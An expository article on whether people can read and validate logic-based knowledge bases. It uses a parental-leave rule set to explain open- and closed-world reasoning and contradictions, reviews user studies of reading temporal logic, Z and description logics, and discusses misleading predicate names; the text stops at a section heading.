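# How well people can read and check knowledge bases written in formal logic

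## What a logic-based knowledge base is and what it means to inspect one

A logic-based knowledge base is a set of facts and rules written in a formal language, from which a program derives conclusions. Researchers have built such systems since the early decades of artificial intelligence, for quite different uses. Expert systems hold specialists' working rules and give advice, for instance on a diagnosis. Ontologies define the classes and relations of a domain, and medicine has very large ones, such as SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records. Common-sense collections like Cyc, which started in 1984, hold everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. Other systems encode law and company policy, so that a program can work out a tax bill or check a claim against a staff handbook.

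Supporters often call logic-based knowledge bases transparent because someone who knows the notation can read every statement in them. But that person may still not understand the knowledge base as a whole, even if it has only five statements.

### A small knowledge base about parental leave

Suppose an employer wants a program to decide who may take parental leave. The program needs names for individuals, which logicians call constants; *ana* is one. It also needs predicates, symbols for properties and relations. Employee is a predicate that takes one argument, so Employee(ana) means that Ana is an employee. PartOf(x, y) would take two. The employer writes two rules:

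Rule 1: ∀x(Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ Over12Months(x) → Eligible(x))

Rule 2: ∀x(Contractor(x) → ¬Employee(x))

The quantifier ∀x means "for every x", and ∃x means "there is an x". ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". In English, the rules are that every full-time employee with over 12 months' service is eligible, and that no contractor is an employee. Three facts complete the file: Employee(ana), FullTime(ana) and Over12Months(ana).

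The example is close to commercial practice. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that translates a chatbot's answer into logic and tests it against a customer's rules. One sample rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes a full-time worker with more than 12 months' tenure eligible for parental leave.

Each of the five statements is an axiom, something the knowledge base takes as true. What follows from axioms has an exact definition. In *5.1 Propositions*, a section of their textbook on artificial intelligence, David Poole and Alan Mackworth call any way the world could be an interpretation, and any interpretation in which all the axioms are true a model. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every model. The program that computes entailments is the reasoner. For Ana it can proceed like this:

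1. Rule 1 holds for everyone, so it holds for Ana: Employee(ana) ∧ FullTime(ana) ∧ Over12Months(ana) → Eligible(ana).
2. The three facts together give the part before the arrow.
3. From "if A then B" and A, infer B (the step logicians call modus ponens): Eligible(ana).

Eligible(ana) is true in every model of the five axioms, so the knowledge base entails it. Other conclusions are harder to see. For example, the knowledge base also entails that Ana is not a contractor, even though no axiom mentions both Ana and contractors. Under Rule 2, contractors are not employees, and one of the facts is that Ana is an employee.

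### Bo, and what the axioms leave open

Now the employer adds a sixth axiom, Contractor(bo). Rule 2 yields ¬Employee(bo). Asked whether Bo is eligible for leave, many readers will say no, on the grounds that Bo is not an employee.

The knowledge base entails neither Eligible(bo) nor ¬Eligible(bo), because each is true in some model of the axioms. In one model, Ana is the full-time, long-serving employee, Bo is the contractor, and both are eligible. Rule 1 is true there because it applies only to people who meet all three conditions, and Bo does not. Rule 2 and the facts are also true. A second model differs only in that Bo is not eligible, and it too satisfies every axiom. Rule 1 gives one way of becoming eligible, and nothing in the file excludes others.

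This answer rests on the open-world assumption, under which anything the axioms neither state nor entail is unknown. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), Raymond Reiter contrasted it with the closed-world assumption, using a table of which teachers teach which students. Under the open-world assumption, a reasoner asked who does not teach student B returns nobody, because the table contains no negative facts. Reiter called this result counterintuitive. Listing the negative facts is seldom practical, since they usually far outnumber the positive ones, so he described a convention that most databases already followed. This convention, the closed-world assumption, takes the negation of a positive fact as true if no proof of the fact exists. Under it, the reasoner finds no proof of Eligible(bo) and concludes that Bo is not eligible.

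Under the closed-world assumption, Bo is ineligible, as expected, but he would still be ineligible if Rule 2 were deleted. Reiter showed that purely negative rules, such as "no contractor is an employee", never affect closed-world answers in a consistent Horn knowledge base, where each rule has at most one positive conclusion. Readers would naturally cite Rule 2 as the reason Bo is ineligible, but without the closed-world assumption, that rule is not enough to establish it.

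The closed-world assumption also has drawbacks. Reiter pointed out that it presumes total knowledge of the domain. If a clerk enters a new employee and leaves the length of service blank, the reasoner concludes that the employee does not qualify for leave. Conclusions are also provisional. If the employer later adds a rule that grants leave to contractors, the closed-world reasoner must withdraw its conclusion about Bo, whereas an open-world reasoner would not have drawn one. Ontologies in OWL, the standard ontology language of the web, use the open-world assumption, while databases and the programming language Prolog mostly use the closed-world assumption. A reader cannot tell from the text of an axiom which assumption applies.

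Readers expect the negative answer anyway because people often conclude "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A", a fallacy called denying the antecedent. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) cites earlier experiments with abstract sentences in which around 55% of people drew this inference, while nearly everyone drew modus ponens. People are probably more likely to draw it from a rule about parental leave, because the rule grants a permission. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (Sakama, 2023) reviews psychological studies showing that people are more likely to rephrase "if" as "only if" when a sentence concerns permission or obligation. For example, "A customer can drink alcohol if he is over 18" becomes "A customer can drink alcohol only if he is over 18". Sakama adds that people would expect a machine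 to draw the negative conclusion too, rather than report "unknown".

"Fallacy" is a little harsh here. Someone who reads "full-time employees with over 12 months' service are eligible" in a staff handbook is probably right that the employer's list is complete, even though the axiom doesn't imply it. Clark's completion, a standard operation in logic, treats rules the way this reader does. As the same textbook explains in *5.6 Complete Knowledge Assumption*, it gathers all the rules that lead to a conclusion and turns "if" into "if and only if". Applied to Rule 1, it makes the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient. Under the open-world assumption, an author who wants this has to write the converse explicitly: ∀x(Eligible(x) → Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ Over12Months(x)). With that axiom in the file, Bo's ineligibility follows in every model, and the derivation now depends on Rule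 2.

### One contradiction entails everything

Suppose Bo's contract turns into a permanent job, and a clerk adds Employee(bo) without removing Contractor(bo). Rule 2 still yields ¬Employee(bo). The knowledge base is now inconsistent, meaning that no interpretation makes all its axioms true.

The contradiction about Bo also affects conclusions about everyone else. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement is true in every model of the knowledge base. An inconsistent knowledge base has no models, so there is none in which a statement could be false, and every statement is entailed. A derivation shows how this happens for Ana. Employee(bo) implies "Bo is an employee or Ana is not eligible", since an "or" needs only one true side. ¬Employee(bo) rules out the first side, so Ana is not eligible. The earlier proof that she is eligible still holds, so the knowledge base now entails both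 that she is eligible and that she is not.

Some languages make the collapse part of their definitions. In answer set programming, a rule language that Sakama works with, a set of conclusions that contains both a statement and its negation must also contain every statement the language can express. Practical tools try to detect contradictions earlier. AWS returns a separate result, IMPOSSIBLE, when the customer's question or the rules contain a contradiction, and lists the rules that conflict.

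The closed-world assumption can produce a contradiction from consistent axioms. Reiter's example amounts to a file containing only "Ana or Bo works nights". The reasoner can prove neither "Ana works nights" nor "Bo works nights", so it adds the negation of each, and together these contradict the axiom. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn knowledge base. Rules 1 and 2 are therefore safe, but a file with "or" in its conclusions may not be.

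### The claim of transparency

The case for telling a machine things in sentences goes back to John McCarthy, who proposed a program called the Advice Taker in the late 1950s. In *Programs with Common Sense* he expected that a person could improve its behaviour "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of the program or of what it already held. He compared this with learning programs of the day such as Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved by adjusting numerical weights on the features of a position. McCarthy wrote that this worked for changes the programmer had foreseen, but that no existing scheme could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers. He also objected to nerve nets, the ancestors of today's neural networks, because a small change in behaviour that is easy to describe at a high level has no simple counterpart in the net.

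McCarthy emphasised telling the machine things, while later authors put more weight on reading what it holds. *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle's paper on neurosymbolic research, which combines neural networks with logic, says the main advantage of McCarthy's idea is that outside observers can scrutinise and understand the representation and that people can improve the system by making statements to it. For contrast, Belle quotes an interview with Geoffrey Hinton in which a neural network learns when the numbers that stand for its connections change. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, likewise ask for curated knowledge that humans can examine and verify. They grant that large language models perform very well on tasks that need knowledge of the world, but object that this knowledge is mostly implicit and that the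 output comes without formal guarantees.

There is a good deal in this. A person can ask whether Rule 2 is true without looking at Rule 1, can take the question to a lawyer, and can strike the rule out if the answer is no. Nobody can agree or disagree with a single weight of 0.37. Logic is also compact. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 5.1*, claim that formulas are easier to check and debug than tables of what could be true, and the leave example bears them out. Five predicates allow 32 combinations for one person and 1,024 for two, and the two rules stay the same length however many people the employer hires. (The comparison in the lecture is with tables, though. It is no evidence about neural networks.)

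Even at this scale, McCarthy looks too optimistic in thinking that a person adding a statement would need to know little of what the system already contains. The clerk who added Employee(bo) needed to know about Rule 2 and an old entry for Bo. The clerk lacked that knowledge, so adding one true, readable sentence made every answer worthless, including those about Ana.

### Four different tasks called inspection

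"Inspecting" a knowledge base can mean any of four activities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Reading an axiom means understanding what a single formula means, which researchers can test by asking people to translate between logic and English. In a pen-and-paper study in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* (2019), each participant received ten axioms with three candidate translations for each, and stated how confident they were in every candidate. One of the harder axioms was "UndergradStudent SubClassOf not (hasDegree some Degree)", which means that no undergraduate student has a degree. People's results on such tasks are mixed.

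Predicting what the axioms jointly entail is a different skill. A reader can translate Rule 1, Rule 2 and Contractor(bo) correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about Bo, because the answer depends on how the statements combine and on whether the world is assumed to be open or closed. It also depends on what is missing from the file, which a reader can't discover by rereading the lines that are there.

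Validation means judging whether the axioms match the world or a source text, which cannot be done from within the logic. Poole and Mackworth's *5.1 Propositions* explains that the computer has no access to the interpretation the designer intends, and that if some axioms are false in that interpretation, the answers carry no guarantee. Ana, for example, may in fact work three days a week, or the rule may differ from the handbook. In its advice on preparing documents, AWS gives as a model of clarity a sentence that grants leave to full-time employees with "at least 12 months" of service. If the employer's handbook contained that sentence, Rule 1 would be a mistranslation, because someone with exactly 12 months would be entitled to leave under the text but not under the rule. Both versions read well, so a reader would find the difference only by comparing them. (The AWS sentence and the AWS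 sample rule are separate illustrations, so AWS has made no error here.)

The last judgement is whether the reasoner is right. A sound reasoner derives only what the axioms entail, and a complete one can derive everything they entail. A proof is evidence about whether the reasoner is right, and about little else. Each of the three steps in the proof about Ana is valid because of its form, so a simple program can check them without using the meanings of the words. The proof still works if P1 replaces Employee, P2 replaces Eligible and c replaces *ana* throughout. It would also work if Ana had left the company years ago, because it establishes only that the conclusion is true if the axioms are. It cannot establish that the axioms are true, or that the person who approved Rule 1 understood it. It shows the reader that this one conclusion follows, but doesn't help them predict the next.

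A proof also supports only an answer that the reasoner derives. When the reasoner reports "unknown" for Bo, there is no proof to examine, and the reasoner might have missed one. A pair of models like the two worlds described earlier, one with Bo eligible and one with Bo ineligible, would show that the rules don't settle whether Bo is eligible. AWS supplies such a pair when it returns SATISFIABLE, its result for claims that the rules leave open.

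The distinction came up as soon as McCarthy presented his paper. His example used a relation "at" that he took to be transitive, so if I am at my desk and the desk is at home, I am at home. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that if "at" means "in the immediate neighbourhood of", transitivity fails, because it would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had meant the relation between a place and a sub-place, and that "at" was only a convenient label. Neither man disputed that step of the derivation, but they disagreed about what an axiom meant and whether it was true, and no proof could have settled that. McCarthy conceded in the same discussion that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed."

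The division of labour has not changed since. *5.5 Knowledge-Level Debugging*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, states it as a rule for finding errors: a sound procedure produces a false answer only if the proof used a false axiom. AWS says that in its own tool, language models translate the text into logic and may get it wrong, while the solver's step is mathematically sound if the translation is correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

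## How accurately people read logical statements

The case for transparency assumes that people usually understand the axioms they read. Authors often claim this but seldom test it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 for papers that mention both temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and words like "interpretable" or "transparency". Of the 38 papers found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications, the formulas that state what a system must do. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than the authors, and only three cited any supporting research from the social sciences. The search used one query in one database, and a similar count for ontologies might differ.

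A few groups have tested how accurately people read logical statements, using several notations. Participants mostly knew what individual symbols mean. They made more mistakes when drawing conclusions, and did worst when judging everything that a set of formulas allows. The studies differed in their participants as well as their tasks, so the tasks may not fully explain these differences.

### Translating between logic and English

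Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of states, such as a panel of lights that changes step by step. In one common syntax, always(Red) means the red light is on in every state, eventually(Red) means it is on in at least one state, and after(Red) means it is on in the next state. "Red until Green" means the green light is on in some state and the red light is on in every state before it.

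Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied what people get wrong about this small language. The project began when two of them heard a robotics talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. A class of 90 students helped to generate the questions. Three later groups translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, with these shares of wrong answers:

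| Group | Logic to English | English to logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Participants made mistakes about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them, but this gap may be a little misleading. The paper points out that a participant can turn "Red until Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" without understanding it, so the figures for reading probably miss some misunderstandings. Some of the writing errors came from ambiguous English, including 18 formulas in the 2021 class that were correct for an unintended reading. For example, some students who were asked to express that the blue light "will turn on" required it to be off first.

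Many mistakes concerned what a formula leaves unstated. The formula Red → after(after(after(Red))) means that if the red light is on now, it will be on three steps from now. Many participants read it as a rule for every moment, which would need an "always" in front. When they wrote formulas themselves, they left out an "always" that the sentence needed. About half of the 2021 class and nine of the eleven students who thought aloud also accepted "until" when its second half never comes true.

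Researchers made subtler errors. In one question, they had to write a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, and one wrong answer was eventually(Red and after(always(not Red))). This can be read as "at some point red is on, and from then on it is off", but it is also true if the light flashes five times and then stays off, because "eventually" can refer to the last flash. Four of the researchers' answers contained this type of mistake.

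People sometimes recognize that a formal statement they wrote is not what they meant. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants used a formal language to state how objects should be arranged, and also showed it by example. They tended to disagree that the written version captured their intention. The researchers then compared both versions with twelve formulas behind the arrangements that participants had started from. Specifications inferred from the demonstrations scored between 0.74 and 1, while the written ones scored between 0 and 0.86, with nine of the twelve at 0.2 or less.

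### Drawing conclusions from a rule

Z, a notation for specifying software, is closer to a staff handbook than temporal logic is, because it uses the same "and", "or", "if", "not", "all" and "some" as the rules about parental leave. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, in *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, tested 120 people who knew Z, with an average of 4.6 years' experience. In their earlier pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating one short piece of Z into English.

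In the experiment on "if", 40 people answered multiple-choice questions, half of them about colours and shapes and half about realistic systems. Under one realistic rule, if a reactor's cooler is above its maximum temperature, the reactor's status is not OK. Participants learned that the status was not OK and had to say what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the rule does not exclude other causes. Someone who concludes that the cooler is too hot commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. This is related to denying the antecedent, the fallacy that makes Bo look ineligible for leave.

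Participants got modus ponens right 98% of the time and modus tollens (from "if A then B" and "not B", infer "not A") 83% of the time. For the two fallacies, the printed averages are 73% correct for denying the antecedent and 85% for affirming the consequent. These labels are probably swapped, because the paper's discussion describes affirming the consequent as the hardest task, with up to 45% of participants committing that fallacy against up to 30% for denying the antecedent, and its regression model shows the same pattern. Either way, a sizeable minority of trained users drew conclusions that the rule does not support, even though participants had no time pressure and most had a background in formal logic.

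Accuracy rose with years of using Z (a correlation of 0.41). The model predicts accuracy from expertise, the type of inference and the type of material. It gives an expert a 95.6% chance of drawing modus tollens correctly from a rule about a missile system, and a novice about a 43% chance of avoiding the fallacy of affirming the consequent in an abstract task. These predictions are rough because the model accounts for only 18% of the variance in the answers, and the authors present their results as a proof of concept. Realistic material, which uses meaningful names, raised accuracy from 79% to 90% in this experiment, but the abstract group did better on many tasks in the other three experiments.

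*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) found a similar pattern among 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. The students answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly and 79% of those about implications. Rewriting "if A then B" as "not A, or B" made almost no difference (83% and 82.5%), but accuracy fell to 66% when one implication contained another.

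The lowest score, 63%, was for operations whose definitions did not cover every case, such as one for adding an item. To answer correctly, a student had to notice which cases the specification left out. Questions about Bo under the parental-leave rules pose the same difficulty. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer took the scores as a sign that their students knew Z well enough. Siu and colleagues are less impressed, because the best result was for recognising symbols and everyone tested was in the middle of a course on the subject.

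### Judging everything a specification allows

In their main experiment, Siu and colleagues gave participants a task closer to approving a set of rules. The task used signal temporal logic (STL), which sets conditions on numerical quantities over periods of time. For example, a formula might require a robot's x-coordinate to stay below 5 from time 0 to time 10, or to reach 5 at some point in that period.

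Each case showed a map of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification for the plans that the blue team could generate. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. The participant chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game for blue.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
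- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and lets blue lose.

The 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers that included members of the general public and of formal-methods research groups, who specify and verify systems mathematically. They learned the rules and the notation, did practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. The specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols) and appeared as raw formulas, as indented English text with every symbol translated, or as decision trees. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer, and the highest scorer earned an extra $25.

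Accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than guessing at random among the three answers, which would give about 33%, but worse than answering "valid" every time, which would give about 50% because half of the 60 specifications were valid.

Participants were right about valid specifications much more often than they were wrong, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right, by an even larger margin. The paper calls this an affirmation bias and suggests that people looked for one winning plan, found it, and stopped. But one winning plan doesn't show that a specification is valid, because a single losing plan is enough to make it invalid. This bias is worrying in a safety check, whose purpose is to find losing plans.

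The researchers found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants had also judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. These participants were more accurate, but they had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. That task had only two possible answers and concerned one sequence at a time, so the overall scores aren't comparable.

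Neither the format nor the complexity of the specification had a significant effect on accuracy. The complexity result is only weak evidence that complexity doesn't matter, because all the specifications were fairly simple and the longer ones showed a slight tendency towards more errors. The format result counts against the common view that symbols are the obstacle, because participants were no more accurate with the English text, even though they preferred it and several said it was important to spell out the symbols.

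People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, although their scores varied widely. They were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Only 13 people counted as familiar, however, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The less familiar participants were a little more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use. According to the paper, formal-methods researchers usually work with specifications at a higher level and may get little practice in checking them by hand.

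### Asking people to show their work

If people fail because they stop at one winning plan, making them draw plans before they answer might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this in a follow-up with 55 participants, mostly volunteers from the same pool. Participants again decided whether a specification guaranteed a win, but could now answer only "valid" or "invalid". To win, the blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten cases under one of three conditions.

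The control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The second group had to give three winning plans that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing plan that satisfied it before answering "invalid". The third group had to do the same, but software rejected any plan that violated the specification. Participants in this group could give up on a case after three failed attempts, and giving up counted as a wrong answer.

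Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% among those who drew plans without feedback and 67% among those who got feedback. These differences were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and all three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing. The extra work roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. These averages leave out four participants who thought aloud and eight who gave up on the task, half of them in the control group. Accuracy in the first study was 45%, but the second study offered fewer answer choices and excluded people who had stopped trying, so the rise isn't evidence of better reading.

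The drawings help to explain why the exercise helped so little. Without feedback, 34% of the plans violated the specification. Some missed a time limit by one step, and others ignored whole parts of the formula. When a specification was valid, people who answered correctly had usually drawn plans that obeyed it. When it was invalid, plans that obeyed it more often accompanied wrong answers. Participants could understand the constraints well enough to draw three legal, winning plans and still overlook the legal plan that lost. Others seem to have correctly answered "invalid" because of a losing plan that the specification ruled out.

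One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, it could lose only by missing the deadline.

This study did not clearly reproduce the affirmation bias, since whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The design may have contributed to this result. Two of the three groups had to draw three plans to answer "valid" but only one to answer "invalid", so affirming took more work. The evidence for the bias therefore comes from the first study, the reanalysed LTL data and Vinter's work on Z, where Siu and colleagues report that it also occurred. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for low accuracy.

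### English words in place of symbols

English keywords can cause errors of their own. In the LTL tool used by the 2021 class, the operator for "in the next state" was called "after". Some students used it to connect two events, as in ordinary English, and wrote "Red after (not Red)". The tool silently inserted an "and" between terms separated by a space, so it accepted the line but gave it a meaning the students had not intended. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for later classes, with apparently better results. The board that oversees the Alloy modelling language, which the tool extends, agreed to stop inserting "and" at spaces.

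Ontology authors face a similar problem. The Manchester syntax for OWL replaces description logic symbols with words such as "some", "only", "and" and "not" to help people who are not logicians. Warren concludes in *Human reasoning and description logics* that description logics are still difficult. His experiments are closer to knowledge-base work than the robot experiments are. A call for participants, *understanding user difficulties with Description Logics*, describes four groups of eight questions. Each question gave a set of axioms and a proposed inference in simplified Manchester syntax, and the participant judged whether the inference was valid.

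The results are more encouraging than those for temporal logic. Warren, Mulholland and colleagues found that most of the commonly used features gave participants no difficulty, while common misconceptions affected some of the others. The trouble arose with negated conjunctions, with quantifiers, and with properties that can have only one value. Three statements about the employer from the parental-leave example illustrate how these can mislead:

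- "not (Employee and FullTime)" covers everyone who lacks at least one of the two properties. A hasty reader may take it to mean people who are neither employees nor full-time, which would leave out a part-time employee.
- "manages only Contractor" is true of Ana if she manages nobody. In everyday English, "Ana manages only contractors" suggests that she manages some.
- If the property hasManager is functional, each person has at most one manager. It doesn't follow that each manager has only one person to manage, although a reader who mixes up the direction will think so.

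*Making Sense of Description Logics* relates such errors to psychological theories of reasoning. According to one theory, people reason by building mental models of the situations a statement allows, and statements that require more models are harder. This would explain why the negated conjunction is hard, since it is true in three situations: Ana is an employee but not full-time, full-time but not an employee, or neither. Warren's group later proposed additions to the syntax for all three kinds of statement.

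Controlled natural language is a restricted part of English that uses whole sentences rather than just keywords. Each sentence has one fixed translation into logic, so "Every employee is a person" is itself a formal statement. Tobias Kuhn compared one such language, Attempto Controlled English, with a simplified Manchester syntax by asking participants which statements about diagrams of small worlds were true. They understood the English sentences better and needed less time to learn them.

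This is compatible with the STL result, in which English text made no difference. Kuhn's readers checked a statement against a single situation in front of them, so the main difficulty was understanding the sentence. Siu's participants had to consider every plan that the sentences permitted, which is about equally hard in any wording. Natural English may also encourage people to rely on what a sentence usually implies in conversation. Hurley and colleagues cite Vinter's studies for this effect, so they did not offer a full translation into natural language, although they did write the operators as words.

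### Experiments in which people did well

Untrained people can work with temporal logic with some help and a suitable task. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, an interface through which users ask a simulated driving agent for examples of its behaviour. Behind the interface, each request is a formula in a version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences. Participants with no training in logic interpreted and formulated these queries with what the paper calls "remarkable proficiency", and improved as they went along.

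Some participants confused "behind" with "in front of", mixing up whether the agent was behind another car or another car was behind the agent. Readers can make the same mistake with other two-argument predicates, such as PartOf(x, y). Other participants did not understand the constraints on the agent's path and mostly ignored them. The task was also much easier than validation, because a user who asks for a clip of the car changing lanes can see whether the clip matches, and does not have to judge whether every possible drive is safe.

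The strongest evidence that people can read logic comes from inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues set the demanding standard that a learned rule must improve its readers' performance. In their experiments, participants who saw the learned rules classified new cases better than participants who had studied only the examples. This is a good measure of understanding because participants could not succeed just by paraphrasing the rule. However, the rules were short, and participants applied them to one case at a time.

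Lun Ai, Muggleton and others later found that such explanations can also do harm. They taught people simple games with the help of learned rules. Some rules improved play, but others left people playing worse than those who had learned on their own. They explain this with a "cognitive window": a rule has to be simple enough to take in, and applying it must take less mental effort than working out the answer without it, so a correct and readable rule can still be a burden.

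### How far the results apply to knowledge bases

The robot tasks resemble checking a knowledge base. Judging whether every plan allowed by a specification wins has the same form as judging an entailment, with plans as the models and the map and game rules as extra axioms. An allowed plan that loses is a counterexample, just as the world in which Bo is eligible is a counterexample to the claim that the leave rules exclude him. The answer "no plan can satisfy it" corresponds to inconsistency.

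So the tendency to stop at one favourable case should matter for knowledge bases too. Someone who reads the leave rules and pictures Bo without leave may well stop there, because nothing in the text prompts them to look for the model in which he gets leave. Temporal operators are also unlikely to be the whole problem, because the studies of Z involve no time or movement.

The 45% figure may not carry over to knowledge bases, because part of the difficulty in these games came from the vocabulary. Hurley and colleagues wrote every constraint in absolute coordinates, because a formula about the distance to the goal and to hostile players would have made the task trivial. A competent knowledge-base writer would usually define such predicates, which would make the rules much easier to read, provided the definitions were right. People who maintain a medical ontology or a leave policy also know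 the subject, whereas everyone in the capture-the-flag study was new to the task.

Siu and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about how well people would validate real robots, where training, stakes and expectations would all differ. They ask their field to stop claiming broadly that formal semantics are inherently interpretable, which seems fair on their evidence. Hurley and colleagues note that they tested many complete novices in a single session, and that months of practice might work better. Greenman and colleagues warn that a different logic might have produced different errors, and they leave open whether reading is generally easier than writing. Vinter and colleagues expect their results to hold for notations similar to Z, but they say that someone should check.

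A reader of a knowledge base can also ask the reasoner, which most of these participants could not do. In the third group of the follow-up study, software flagged 108 of the 506 submitted plans, but accuracy still did not improve significantly. That software checked only plans the participants had thought of. A reasoner can search for the counterexample itself, which is the step people found hardest, and this is probably the best reason to expect better results in practice. Someone still has to ask the right question, however, and an employer who is sure that Rule 1 excludes contractors has no reason to ask about Bo.

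## What the names of predicates tell a reader and what they hide

In one of the experiments on Z, participants reasoned more accurately about reactors and coolers than about colours and shapes. Familiar names can evidently help people with rules that they would otherwise get wrong. An automated reasoner uses only the pattern in which symbols recur, so the choice of names does not affect its conclusions. Human readers also draw on what the English words bring to mind, some of which may not be in the axioms.

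### Renaming every symbol

The proof that Ana is eligible still works under new names, and renaming preserves entailment in general. Let ρ be a renaming that replaces predicates with predicates and constants with constants, keeps each predicate's number of arguments, and never maps two different symbols to the same one. Let ρ(K) and ρ(φ) be the knowledge base K and the statement φ after renaming. Then K entails φ exactly when ρ(K) entails ρ(φ).

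To prove this, suppose K does not entail φ, so some interpretation makes every axiom of K true and φ false. Let a second interpretation have the same individuals, with ρ(Employee) true of exactly the individuals that Employee is true of in the first, and likewise for every other symbol. A formula is true in the first interpretation exactly when its renamed version is true in the second. The second interpretation therefore makes ρ(K) true and ρ(φ) false, so ρ(K) does not entail ρ(φ). Because ρ is one-to-one, the same argument works in the other direction.

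In the rules about parental leave, let P1 replace Employee, P2 Eligible, P3 FullTime, P4 Over12Months and P5 Contractor, and let c replace *ana*:

Rule 1: ∀x(P1(x) ∧ P3(x) ∧ P4(x) → P2(x))

Rule 2: ∀x(P5(x) → ¬P1(x))

Facts: P1(c), P3(c), P4(c)

The reasoner derives P2(c) and ¬P5(c), the counterparts of "Ana is eligible" and "Ana is not a contractor". But nothing in the file now shows that it is about staff or leave. A garage could use the same file, with P1 meaning "registered", P3 "insured", P4 "roadworthy", P2 "allowed on the road" and P5 "scrapped".

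The one-to-one condition is necessary. If someone replaced both Employee and Contractor with P1, Rule 2 would become ∀x(P1(x) → ¬P1(x)), which means nothing has the property P1. The fact P1(c) would then make the knowledge base inconsistent.

Now keep the original names and change only Eligible, to Ineligible:

∀x(Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ Over12Months(x) → Ineligible(x))

The reasoner goes through the same three steps and derives Ineligible(ana). A manager who looks Ana up will refuse her the leave that the employer meant to grant. The proof is valid, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

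A reasoner treats Eligible and Ineligible as unrelated symbols unless an axiom connects them, because the prefix "In" has no logical meaning. Without such an axiom, a file can contain both Eligible(ana) and Ineligible(ana) and still be consistent.

### McDermott's test

Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticised his fellow AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a program does. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that this researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He thought the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

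McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. Programs of the time represented "happiness is a state of mind" as a link called IS-A between two nodes, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Replacing the second name with a generated symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "which looks much more dubious".

Even the name IS-A leads readers to expect too much. According to a summary by Ireson-Paine, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott spent three pages on its misuse. One difficulty is that English uses "is a" for different relations. "Ana is an employee" puts an individual in a class, while "an employee is a person" puts one class inside another. Together they imply that Ana is a person. But "Ana is an employee" and "employee is a job category" don't imply that Ana is a job category, although a program that simply follows IS-A links would conclude that she is.

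Some grand names stop impressing people over time. O'Reilly's *And the Word Became Mechanical* quotes McDermott on GPS, an early program whose name stood for "General Problem Solver". By the time McDermott wrote, GPS had become "a colorless term" for a not very clever program that solved puzzles. Mitchell finds newer grand names among benchmarks. When programs outscored people on datasets named after reading comprehension, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

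Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the test further in *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He replaces every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and asks whether the statement is about hamburgers, apples or happiness. He writes, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." He then suggests that people ask of their own beliefs whether they could work them out again if they forgot them. A program that merely stores Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen cannot recover the entry after someone deletes it, but a program that can add does not need the entry.

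### What a knowledge base loses with its names

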